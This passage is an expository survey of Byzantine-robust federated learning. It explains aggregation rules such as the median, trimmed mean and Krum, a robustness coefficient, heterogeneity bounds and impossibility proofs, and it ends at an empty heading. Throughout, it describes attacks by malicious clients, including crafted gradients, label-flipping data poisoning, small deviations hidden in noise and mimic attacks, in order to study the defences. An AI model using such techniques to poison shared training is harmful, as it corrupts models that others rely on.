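# Data heterogeneity and the limits of Byzantine-robust federated learning

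## Federated learning, Byzantine users and robust averaging

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that never leaves the people or organisations who hold it. The participants, which papers call users, clients or workers, may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each user uses its own data to compute an update to the shared model and sends it to a central server, which combines all the updates into one. Its uses include keyboard prediction on mobile phones and medical imaging across several institutions.

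Keeping data with the users protects their privacy but weakens security, because the server cannot check where an update came from or whether the user computed it correctly. *SpectralKrum* (2025), which proposes a defence against false updates, starts from this problem. Byzantine-robust federated learning is the search for training methods that still produce a good model when some users send wrong or malicious updates. The basic condition is an honest majority, meaning that if f of the n users misbehave, f must be below n/2. Much of the early theory also assumed that honest users all hold the same kind of data, which is seldom true in practice.

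### One training round

A model is a list of d numbers, the parameter vector θ. A loss function ℓ(θ; x) measures the model's error on one data point x. The gradient of the loss is a vector that points in the direction of fastest increase. Training moves θ in many small steps against the gradient.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, describe the basic procedure for n users and a server. Round t runs as follows.

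1. The server sends the current model, θₜ₋₁, to all users.
2. Each honest user computes the gradient of its own loss at θₜ₋₁ and sends it back. A misbehaving user may send any vector at all.
3. The server puts the n vectors it has received through an aggregation rule F, a function that turns them into a single vector Rₜ.
4. The server moves the model by a small multiple γ of that vector (the learning rate), so that θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − γRₜ.

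After T rounds, the server returns the model at which Rₜ had the smallest norm, because when the gradient is close to zero, no small step will lower the loss much further.

Working systems depart from this in several ways. Users with large datasets compute the gradient on a random batch of their data, which takes less computation but adds noise. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) studies a variant in which each user sends a running average of its recent gradients (its momentum) to reduce that noise. In federated averaging, the usual method on phones, each user takes several steps on its own data and sends the changed parameters, and the server often selects only some users in each round. F has the same role in all these variants, since the attacks and all the information the server gets about the users' data still pass through step 3.

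### What the server is trying to minimise

Suppose that user i draws its data from a distribution Dᵢ. Data points are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each is an independent draw from one and the same distribution; users have i.i.d. data, in the sense that matters here, when they all share a single D. The user's population loss is its expected loss on a fresh draw from Dᵢ, and its empirical loss is the average over the m points it actually holds:

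$$L_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}[\ell(\theta;x)],\qquad \hat L_i(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \ell(\theta;x_{i,k}).$$

A user can compute only the empirical loss. The population loss is what the empirical loss would approach if the user could collect data forever.

Averaging the losses of all n users would make no sense as a goal, because a misbehaving user may have no meaningful loss. The target is the honest loss, the average over the set H of honest users:

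$$L_H(\theta)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}L_i(\theta).$$

Papers differ on which losses go into this average. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use the empirical losses, whereas Ruan, Wang and Liu use the population losses. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, give both, and have every honest user draw a fresh batch in each round so that its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. The choice affects what a guarantee covers. If a model nearly minimises the empirical honest loss, it fits the data that honest users already have, but it may not do as well on new data from them.

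For neural networks, finding the minimum of the honest loss is computationally intractable in general. The usual aim is instead a stationary point, a model at which the gradient of that loss is zero or close to it.

### Byzantine users and data poisoning

A Byzantine user, a term from distributed computing, is one that may send anything to the server and whose identity the server does not know. The cause may be a software bug, broken hardware, corrupted data or a deliberate attack. The standard threat model is harsher than most real faults. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that Byzantine users know the aggregation rule, see every honest user's vector before choosing their own, and can collude. It also assumes that the server is reliable and treats a missing update as zero. A proof under these assumptions also covers every weaker attacker,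 but an attack that succeeds under them may need knowledge that a real attacker would not have.

Data poisoning is a narrower attack in which the user corrupts its data, for example by changing labels or inserting false text, and then computes its update exactly as the protocol requires. The attacker needs only an account and doesn't have to tamper with the training software. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) notes that Facebook removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Because one person can control many users, most users may not be honest even if most people are.

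### Five aggregation rules

The server can combine the n updates by taking their **mean**. This is the natural choice if everyone is honest, because the average of the honest gradients is the gradient of the honest loss. But Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine user can make the mean equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the other updates.

To compute the **coordinate-wise median**, the server takes the middle of the n values for each of the d entries. With an honest majority, every entry of the result lies between two values that honest users sent. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) contains an early analysis of gradient descent with this rule and with the trimmed mean.

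The **trimmed mean** also works entry by entry. The server discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) states the same rule with a fixed fraction β cut from each end. In both versions, the server must set an upper limit on the number of Byzantine users in advance, which the median does not require.

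The **geometric median** is the vector with the smallest total distance to the n updates. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the mean instead. Without the square, an update's influence on the result does not grow with its distance. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

**Krum** selects the received update closest to its neighbours. In the original version, by Blanchard and colleagues, the server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others and selects the one with the lowest score. Their proof requires 2f + 2 < n. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes the number of neighbours so that the rule works for every f below n/2.

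### Seven users who agree

Suppose seven users each send a single number as their update. Five are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the honest mean is 1.0. The other two are Byzantine and both send 100. The mean of all seven is 205/7, or about 29.3, which makes the model's step nearly thirty times too long, while the median is still 1.0.

Sending 100 is a crude attack. If the two attackers each send −6 instead, the mean becomes −1.0, and the model takes a step of the correct length in the opposite direction. In a third attack, they coordinate by sending different values, one 100 and the other 17.5.

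| Rule | Attackers send 100, 100 | Attackers send −6, −6 | Attackers send 100, 17.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.3 | −1.0 | 17.5 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Krum counts only near neighbours to guard against attacks like the one in the last column. A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which is always the update nearest the overall mean. In this attack, one Byzantine user submits 100, which moves the mean to 17.5, and a second submits 17.5 and is selected. Blanchard and colleagues used this collusion to show that the simpler rule tolerates one Byzantine user but not two. Krum leaves the distant update out of the honest users' scores, and 17.5 scores badly because no other update is close to it. Krum may still select a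 Byzantine update, but only one whose score is at least as good as every honest update's, and such an update cannot be far from the honest ones.

In this example, the attackers cannot change the median. Whatever two numbers they send, the median is the fourth of the seven sorted values, and it lies between the second and fourth smallest honest values, both of which are 1.0. The attackers can move the trimmed mean, but only between 0.97 and 1.03. They have almost no influence because the honest users sent almost the same number.

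### Measuring a rule: the robustness coefficient

The robustness coefficient κ (kappa) turns this dependence into a definition. It is the largest possible ratio of a rule's squared error, measured from the honest mean, to the variance of the honest updates. In the form that Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give it,

$$\kappa(F)=\sup_{x_1,\dots,x_n,\;S}\ \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2}.$$

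The supremum is over every group S of n − f users and every set of n vectors the users might send, and x̄_S is the mean of the updates from S. The definition excludes the case where the numerator and denominator are both zero. The server does not know which n − f users are honest, so a rule has a small κ only if its output is close enough to the mean of every group that might be the honest one. The definition adapts one from *Fixing by Mixing*, where Allouah and colleagues called a rule (f, κ)-robust if κ is any upper bound on this ratio. Bareilles and colleagues take the smallest such bound, which gives each rule one number.

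In the seven-user example, the honest variance is 0.004. When both attackers send 100, the mean's squared error is about 800 and the ratio is about 200,000. Larger false values would increase the ratio without limit, so the mean has infinite κ. The trimmed mean's ratio is 0.28 and the median's is zero, but these are for one set of updates, while κ is the worst case over all possible sets. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 2/3 for seven users and two attackers and grows without limit as f approaches n/2. For the same n and f, *Fixing by Mixing* gives upper bounds of 6.7 for the trimmed mean, 10 for Krum and 11.1 for either median. Bareilles and colleagues later lowered Krum's bound to 9.7. These upper bounds don't determine which rule does better on a given set of updates. In the example above, the median has the smallest error despite having the highest bound.

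### Measuring disagreement: G and B

Since κ multiplies the variance of the honest updates, a guarantee for training also needs some limit on that variance. The older assumption, G-gradient dissimilarity, is a uniform limit. For every θ,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2\le G^2.$$

(G,B)-gradient dissimilarity lets the limit grow with the gradient of the honest loss:

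$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla L_H(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

The last term vanishes at the model that minimises the honest loss, leaving only G². G therefore measures how much the honest users' gradients differ at that model, where their average is zero. They differ there when the users' own best models differ. B measures how fast this disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. Ruan and colleagues describe B as a difference in scale between the users' gradients and the average gradient.

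Two small examples show how G and B differ. Suppose one honest user has the loss (θ − 1)²/2 and another has (θ + 1)²/2. Their gradients, θ − 1 and θ + 1, are each exactly 1 away from the average for every θ, so G = 1 and B = 0 fully describe the difference. *Robust Distributed Learning*, by Allouah and colleagues, uses the second example to show that the older assumption fails even for least-squares regression. One user holds the single data point (1, 0) and the other holds (0, 1), and the model multiplies the first number by θ to predict the second. The gradients are θ and 0, and their variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. The squared gradient of the honest loss is also θ²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough. Both losses are minimized at θ = 0, since the second user's loss is the same for every θ, and the users differ only in how much their gradients change as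 θ moves away from 0.

G and B measure the size of the disagreement but not its cause. Population heterogeneity is a difference between the distributions Dᵢ, so it remains however much data each user collects. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it fundamental heterogeneity and give the example of people who would complete the phrase "vaccines are" in different ways. Empirical heterogeneity is any difference between the datasets or gradients that users actually have, including differences that arise only because each user has a small sample.

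The seven-user example has almost none of either. *SpectralKrum* observes that most guarantees for robust aggregation assume that honest updates cluster tightly around a common mean, as they do in this example. *LEAN* (2026), on the federated fine-tuning of models, calls the median, the trimmed mean and Krum brittle when honest users' data differ. *LEAN* is a method for users with differing data, and it assumes that every participant is honest to avoid having to distinguish Byzantine users from unusual ones. Anyone running a server who cannot make that assumption needs to know what an honest majority guarantees when honest users' updates differ.

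## Proofs for users who share one distribution

When all honest users draw their data from one distribution D, they have the same population loss. If each of them could also compute the gradient of that loss exactly, an honest majority would be enough to make training go as well as it would without Byzantine users. But real users have finite datasets and compute noisy gradients, so most of the theory for this case is about how much of that guarantee still holds.

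### Identical gradients

Suppose that every honest user has the same loss L and sends its full gradient.

1. At any model θ, all honest users send the same vector, ∇L(θ).
2. The honest mean is therefore ∇L(θ), and the variance of the honest updates is zero.
3. Since κ compares a rule's squared error with that variance, any difference between the rule's output and the honest mean would mean dividing a positive number by zero, and κ would be infinite. A rule with finite κ must return ∇L(θ) exactly.
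4. The server takes the same step that it would have taken with the honest users alone. This holds in every round, so the Byzantine users have no effect on the final model.

The argument does not depend on the size of κ, and the median does as well here as the trimmed mean. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* treats step 3 as a sanity check for aggregation rules and compares it to majority voting, where n − f users send the same answer and the other f are too few to outvote them.

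The convergence theorem that Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* contains this case. Let M be a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the model moves, and let L* be the lowest value of the honest loss. With the learning rate 1/M, the model θ̂ that the server returns after T rounds satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\rVert^2\le 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4M\,(L_H(\theta_0)-L^*)}{T}.$$

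The first term is an error floor that more rounds cannot lower. It disappears when the honest gradients are identical, because then G = 0. The second term is the usual error from stopping after finitely many rounds, and it halves when T doubles.

### Why the majority has to be honest

The same ideal conditions allow a simple proof that no method works once half the users are Byzantine. The proof compares two situations in which n is even, f = n/2 and the model has a single parameter.

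In one situation, the honest half of the users has the loss (θ − c)²/2, whose minimum is at c, and the Byzantine half behaves exactly as honest users with the loss (θ + c)²/2 would. In a second situation, the roles are reversed. The server receives the same messages from the same users in every round of both situations, so it must return the same model θ̂. The gradient of the honest loss at θ̂ is θ̂ − c in the first situation and θ̂ + c in the second. These differ by 2c, so at least one of them is c or more in absolute value. Since c can be as large as we like, no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error.

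If f is above n/2, n − f Byzantine users can imitate a rival group of the same size as the honest one, and the remaining 2f − n can send any messages that are the same in both situations. Randomizing does not help the server, because its outputs have the same probabilities in both situations, so the two expected errors still add up to at least 2c.

Data poisoning is enough for this attack, which works whether or not the server remembers earlier rounds. A server with some data points it has verified itself could tell which group was right, so *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* exempts such servers from the limit of one half.

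### How far apart finite samples put honest users

A user with m data points computes the average of m gradients, one for each point. Suppose that each of the d coordinates of a single-point gradient has variance σ². Averaging m independent points reduces the variance of each coordinate to σ²/m, and adding up the d coordinates gives an expected squared distance of σ²d/m from the true gradient. A typical user's gradient is therefore about

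$$\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$$

away from the true one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use this calculation to explain why users of large models disagree even when they share a distribution. For σ = 1 and a model with one million parameters, the distance is 100 when each user has 100 data points, 10 when each has 10,000, and 1 when each has a million. Whether 100 is a lot depends on the length of the true gradient. If all of its million entries were 0.01, its length would be 10, and each user's update would consist mostly of noise.

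This would matter less without attackers, because the server could average the noise away. With 100 users, 10 of them Byzantine, m = 100 and d = one million, the mean of the 90 honest gradients is about 100/√90, or 10.5, from the true gradient. But the server can't tell which 90 gradients are honest. The honest variance is about 10,000, and no rule has κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 here, so the best bound that κ can give on the distance between the rule's output and the honest mean is about 35. The Byzantine users can do harm again because the honest ones no longer agree. This bound covers the worst case over all possible sets of updates, and random samples from one distribution are far from that case. A sharper analysis has to use the fact that the disagreement comes from sampling.

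### How fast the error falls with more data

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, by Yin and colleagues, contains such an analysis. Each of n users holds m points from one distribution and keeps the same points for the whole run. Write α = f/n for the Byzantine share. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere at no less than some fixed rate, the distance between the trained model and the best one falls to the following order, if one leaves out constants, logarithms and the dimension d:

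$$\text{median: }\ \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac1m,\qquad \text{trimmed mean: }\ \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The term α/√m is the error that Byzantine users can add. Honest gradients scatter over a distance of order 1/√m, and attackers who stay within that scatter can shift the result by an amount proportional to their number. The term 1/√(nm) is the usual statistical error for nm data points, which is present even without an attack.

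The median's extra 1/m comes from skew. In a skewed distribution the median differs from the mean, so the median of the users' gradients is slightly wrong even if everyone is honest. This error shrinks quickly as m grows, because each user's gradient is an average over m points, and the distribution of such an average is nearly symmetric when m is large. With 100 users, 10 of them Byzantine, the terms compare as follows.

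| Points per user (m) | Attack, α/√m | Sampling, 1/√(nm) | Skew, 1/m (median only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The median has a worse error rate than the trimmed mean when each user has fewer data points than there are users, and about the same rate otherwise. But the trimmed mean requires a stronger assumption, that extreme gradients are exponentially rare, while the median requires only that the gradients' skewness be bounded. The attack term in the trimmed mean's error also grows with the fraction the server trims rather than with α, the true fraction of Byzantine users.

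Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than the first two terms, even when estimating the mean of a normal distribution. In this lower bound, the second term includes the dimension and becomes √(d/(nm)). For a fixed model and any α below one half, all the terms go to zero as m grows, so more data per user restores the guarantee for identical gradients in the limit.

They tested both rules on MNIST, dividing its 60,000 training images of handwritten digits at random among 40 users. Two users were Byzantine and changed every label y to 9 − y. A logistic regression model trained with the plain mean reached 88.0% accuracy without the attack and 76.8% with it. Under attack, the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The attack was simple and did not adapt to the rule.

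### Noise that is new in every round

A gradient computed on a small random batch is noisy even when m is enormous. Let σ_g² be the expected squared distance between such a gradient and the true one. (Most papers call this σ² too; with b points in a batch, it equals σ²d/b in the notation above.)

This noise can spoil training even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give the example of an odd number of users who each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, however many users there are. They found the same effect in a more realistic test, using a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. They shuffled the data and divided it equally among 16 honest users, with batches of a single image. Most gradients came from the two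 most common classes. The median, the geometric median and Krum treated the rest as outliers, and the model's accuracy stopped rising at about 75%, which is the share of those two classes in the data. The trimmed mean did not have this limit.

An attacker can exploit the noise much more effectively by spreading the attack over many rounds. In each round, the Byzantine users send vectors that deviate from the honest mean by no more than an unlucky honest user's might. These deviations are too small to notice, but they add up over many rounds because they always point in the same direction, while the honest users' noise changes direction each round and cancels out.

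Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into a lower bound for every method without memory, meaning any method whose output would stay the same if someone reshuffled the users' names in each round. All five rules from the previous section are of this kind when applied to plain gradients. To see where the bound comes from, suppose the model has one parameter, σ_g = 1, and 10 of 100 users are Byzantine.

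- In the first case, every honest user sends 0 in every round, and the 10 Byzantine users always send 3.33. The honest mean is 0.
- In the second case, nobody attacks. Each user sends 3.33 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 1 and a true mean of 0.33.

In either case a server that looks at one round sees roughly ninety zeros and ten values of 3.33. (The number varies in the second case, and the attackers can copy this variation by sometimes sending 0. The proof deals with it by requiring f to be at least 4(1 + log t) after t rounds.) The server has to give the same answer to both, so it is wrong by at least 0.167 in one of them. In general the squared error is of order

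$$\frac{f}{n}\,\sigma_g^2 .$$

If the loss has curvature μ, the final model's honest loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order (f/n)σ_g²/μ. Adding rounds or users will not reduce this gap if the Byzantine share stays the same.

Ruan and colleagues later showed that the floor can be even higher for a rule with a large κ. They prove that when users share a distribution, robust gradient descent without momentum leaves an average squared gradient of order at most κσ_g², and they construct a problem and an aggregation rule that reach this order. That rule is designed to make the largest error its κ permits, in the same direction each time, so the result limits what can be guaranteed from κ alone, and the median or Krum may do better.

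### How momentum removes the noise floor

A server with a memory can tell the two cases in the example apart easily. In the first, the same ten users send 3.33 every time, and in the second it is a different ten. Local momentum, in which users send running averages of their gradients, gives the server this information without any change to the aggregation rule. In round t, honest user i sends

$$v_i^{(t)}=\beta\,v_i^{(t-1)}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^{(t)},$$

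where g is the new batch gradient and β is a number just below 1. The average reaches back over about 1/(1 − β) rounds. Because an honest user's noise is independent from round to round, averaging reduces its variance, eventually by the factor (1 − β)/(1 + β). At β = 0.99 this is about 1/200, so the honest updates lie some 14 times closer together than before. A constant deviation does not shrink at all under averaging.

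In the first case above, the Byzantine users are now at 3.33 and the honest users at 0. In the second, everyone is near 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The median is nearly right in both cases. Attackers can still send anything, but to go unnoticed they have to stay within a much narrower spread.

Momentum averages in gradients from earlier models, which are out of date. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* distinguishes two errors: drift, the distance between honest users' averages, and deviation, the distance of their mean from the current gradient. Raising β reduces drift but increases deviation. Taking smaller steps as well limits the deviation, because the older gradients stay nearly valid. In the paper, the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and β approaches 1 accordingly. The expected squared gradient then falls in proportion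 to 1/√T, with no floor, for every f below n/2. The theorem covers the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum. Karimireddy and colleagues had proved a similar rate earlier, but their guarantee for centred clipping, the rule they proposed, required a Byzantine share of at most about 10%. In their bound, the part due to the attack is of order σ_g√(α/T), so at a fixed α it shrinks with more rounds but not with more users.

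Experiments agree with the theory fairly well. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* reports tests under four attacks, with 5 Byzantine users out of 15 on MNIST and 5 out of 25 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Resilient rules with momentum (β = 0.99) were nearly as accurate as an ordinary mean with no attackers. Without momentum, the attack that hides in the noise did serious damage. Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with 17 honest users who held similar data and used batches of one image. Without momentum, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging, but adding momentum made them about equal.

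All of this depends on the Byzantine users staying the same from round to round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group could misbehave each round, the lower bound would also apply to methods with memory. They suggest registering participants beforehand, which makes it harder for an attacker to return under a new name.

### How much data is enough

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that large AI models cannot be both accurate and secure, but they make an exception for homogeneous learning. Citing several of the proofs above, they accept that training can resist poisoning if most users are honest and each can supply enough independent data from the same distribution. They doubt that users of large models can supply enough data, even when those users share a distribution, because a user's dataset is usually far smaller than the model.

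Momentum does not remove this doubt. The proofs for momentum assume that each user can always draw a fresh point from D. A real user with m points reuses them, so its running average approaches the gradient of its own empirical loss, which is still about σ√(d/m) from the true gradient. In the theorem of Allouah and colleagues, which concerns empirical losses, G² is then at least about σ²d/m, and the guaranteed floor is at least about 4κσ²d/m. This floor goes to zero as m grows, unlike the floor when users' distributions differ, but m may have to be very large. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a person writes about 300 words a day on electronic devices, which makes 1.1 million words in ten years. If every word counted as an independent data point, the gradient for a model with a trillion parameters would still be about 950σ from the true one. They add that gradients for text are heavy-tailed,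 so a user's sample may be even less representative. Heavy tails would also violate the assumption behind the trimmed mean's rate.

The rates of Yin and colleagues look much less reassuring too once the dimension is back in them. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* gives the limits on the error of the aggregated gradient as

$$\text{median: }\ \frac{\alpha\sqrt d}{\sqrt m}+\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}}+\frac{\sqrt d}{m},\qquad \text{trimmed mean: }\ \frac{\alpha d}{\sqrt m}+\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

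With 100 users, α = 0.1, a million parameters, and a million data points per user, the upper bound is about 100 for the median and 200 for the trimmed mean, ignoring constants. The corresponding lower bound is about 0.1. The theorem for the median also requires, in practice, more than four times as many users as parameters. No federated system could meet this condition for a model with a trillion parameters. However, the condition comes from the method of proof, and nobody has shown that the median fails without it.

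Part of the gap is due to the choice of aggregation rule. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, assuming only that the variance is bounded in every direction, the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean is √d times the optimum for a model with d parameters, or a thousand times for a million parameters. Other robust estimators can avoid this factor because honest sampling noise spreads over all directions, while attackers must push together in one direction to move the model. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the earlier estimators of this type need computation that grows with d² in each round, and that it is unclear whether their better guarantees improve training in practice.

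The other uncertain quantity is σ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the noise is equally large in every coordinate, but do not measure it. The total variance does grow in proportion to d in Yin and colleagues' linear regression example, but if the noise in a large network were concentrated in relatively few directions, the distance between honest users would be much smaller than σ√(d/m).

Smaller models can still train well when data is scarce. In the MNIST test with 40 users, each user had 1,500 images and the logistic regression model had 7,850 parameters, about five times as many, yet the median lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Training can therefore succeed against a crude attack even when a user's gradient is far from the true one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, however, question guarantees against the worst attack, and the proofs for the median and the trimmed mean do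 not resolve their doubt for models with millions of parameters or more.

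## Proofs for users whose data differ

More data per user brings honest updates closer together only when the users draw from the same distribution. When their distributions differ, honest updates still differ, and an attacker can avoid detection by behaving as an honest user with unusual data would. The proofs for this case all describe two groups of users, either of which could be the honest one. The server receives the same messages in both cases, but the two groups have different best models.

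### Seven users who disagree

Suppose seven users send the numbers 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and two of the users are Byzantine. The server has to estimate the mean of the five honest users' numbers.

- If two of the users who sent 5 are Byzantine, the honest numbers are 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, and their mean is 2.
- If two of the users who sent 0 are Byzantine, the honest numbers are 0, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and their mean is 4.

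The seven numbers give no reason to prefer one case over the other. The safest answer is 3, which is wrong by 1 in both cases. Any other answer is wrong by more than 1 in one of them.

| Rule | Output | Error if the honest mean is 2 | Error if the honest mean is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.86 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Median | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Geometric median | 5 | 3 | 1 |
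| Krum | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The two medians and Krum all return 5 because four users sent 5 and only three sent 0. These rules were exact when the honest users agreed, but here they have the largest errors. The plain mean does best only because the attackers sent modest numbers. A single report of 500 would give the mean a very large error, while the trimmed mean would discard that report.

In each case the attackers send a number that some honest user also sent. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) calls this a mimic attack, in which all Byzantine users copy the updates of one honest user. The server cannot filter out the copies and keep the original.

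Robust rules can fail on such data without any attack. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if an odd number of honest users is split about evenly between −1 and +1, the median, the geometric median and Krum all return −1 or +1, although the mean is close to 0. The median failed in the same way when the signs were random noise, but here neither momentum nor larger batches help, because each user sends the same sign in every round.

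The example with seven numbers becomes a training problem if each user i has the loss (θ − xᵢ)²/2, where xᵢ is the number it sent. The honest loss is then lowest at the honest mean, and a model at distance r from that mean has an honest loss r²/2 above the minimum. So in one of the two cases, the server's model has an honest loss at least 0.5 above the minimum, however many rounds the server runs. If xᵢ is the mean of user i's distribution, more data won't lower this bound. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the same squared loss to argue that any limit on estimating a mean is also a limit on training in general.

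### How accurately a server can estimate the honest mean

Their theorem extends the example to any number of users and dimensions. Suppose every user's vector lies in a ball of radius Δ around the origin. Then for every aggregation rule F there are n such vectors, and an honest group H of n − f users, with

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_H\rVert^2>\frac{f^2}{2(n-f)^2}\,\Delta^2 .$$

The proof takes four steps.

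1. Choose any direction u of length one. Let n − f users send −Δu and the other f send Δu.
2. If the n − f users who agree are the honest ones, the honest mean is −Δu.
3. But f of those users might be Byzantine instead. The honest group then consists of the remaining n − 2f and the f users who sent Δu, and its mean is −Δu + (2f/(n − f))Δu.
4. These two means are 2fΔ/(n − f) apart, so the rule's output is at least fΔ/(n − f) away from one of them.

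Squaring the last distance gives twice the figure in the theorem. According to a footnote in the paper, any constant below 1 could replace the 1/2. For seven users whose numbers lie between 0 and 5, the ball is centred at 2.5 with a radius of 2.5. The distance in step 4 is then 2/5 of 2.5, or 1, which is the error in the example.

The arrangement in step 1 also explains why no rule has κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose five users send 0 and two send 5. The users who send 0 might be the honest group, and their variance is zero, so a rule with finite κ must return 0. But if the honest numbers are 0, 0, 0, 5 and 5, their mean is 2 and their variance is 6. The ratio of squared error to variance is then 4/6, or f/(n − 2f). If all seven users are honest, the true mean is 1.43 and the rule is wrong by that amount, although nobody has attacked. Ruan and colleagues cite a general form of this result by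 Yang and colleagues (2025), which says that even without an attack, the squared error of a robust rule can reach f/(n − f) times the variance of the updates. In the example this ratio is exactly 2/5.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues apply the theorem to a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. They write that the squared distance between the estimated and the true honest mean then cannot be made smaller than 10⁶. That figure uses the sharper constant, while the theorem as stated gives a bound of about 5 × 10⁵.

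Both figures are large almost entirely because of an assumption about Δ. The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the theorem. It enters the illustration because the paper assumes that Δ grows in proportion to √d, as it would if each entry of a user's vector had a typical size of about 1. Then Δ² is 10¹², and the theorem's bound is only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ times Δ². In terms of distance, the unavoidable error is between 700 and 1,000, for vectors whose norm may be as large as a million.

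An error of a tenth of a percent of Δ can still matter if the honest mean is short, as it is when users' vectors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. If a million users each sent a vector of length one million in an independent random direction, their mean would be only about 1,000 long, and an error of 1,000 could reverse it. The theorem does not show that attackers could cause this error in such a population, because its proof uses two tight clusters at opposite ends of the ball. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not measure Δ or the length of the honest mean for any model. Their illustration shows that one attacker in a thousand can cause some error that no rule removes, but not that this error would damage a large model.

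### The error floor in training

A radius Δ limits every user, whereas G limits only the average squared difference between the honest gradients and their mean. G is the weaker restriction because a few honest users can still be very far from the rest. Karimireddy and colleagues use such users to prove an error floor for training, in a construction with one parameter and a curvature μ.

Suppose first that nobody is Byzantine. Most users, n − f of them, have the loss μθ²/2, and the other f have

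$$\frac{\mu}{2}\theta^2-G\sqrt{\frac nf}\;\theta .$$

The average loss has its minimum at √(f/n)·G/μ. The variance of the gradients is G²(1 − f/n) at every θ, which is within the limit. Now suppose instead that the f unusual users are Byzantine and only pretend to have that loss. The honest loss is then μθ²/2, with its minimum at 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so in one of them its model is at least half the gap away from the best one. Hence

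$$L_H(\hat\theta)-L_H^*\ \ge\ \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac fn\,G^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac14\cdot\frac fn\,G^2$$

in at least one case. (The paper prints 1/4 instead of 1/8 in the first bound, which omits the factor of one half in the loss. The order is the same.) The bound does not depend on how many gradients the users compute or how long the server trains. The paper also proves that robust training with momentum can bring the squared gradient down to this order, so the floor of order (f/n)G² is the right one when G is the only limit on heterogeneity.

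With 100 users, 10 in the unusual group, and G = μ = 1, the unusual users' own best model is 3.16, and the best model for the honest users is either 0.316 or 0. These numbers are close to those in the random-noise example, but remembering earlier rounds does not help the server here, because the same ten users deviate in every round of both cases.

As the number of attackers decreases, the floor also falls more slowly than the mean-estimation theorem would suggest. The unavoidable distance is proportional to f/n under a hard limit Δ, but to √(f/n) when only the variance is limited, because a smaller group of unusual users can be further from the rest without raising the variance. If one user in a thousand is Byzantine, attackers can impersonate an honest user whose gradient is about 32G from everyone else's, and the unavoidable error in the gradient is about 1.6% of G.

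### When exact recovery is possible

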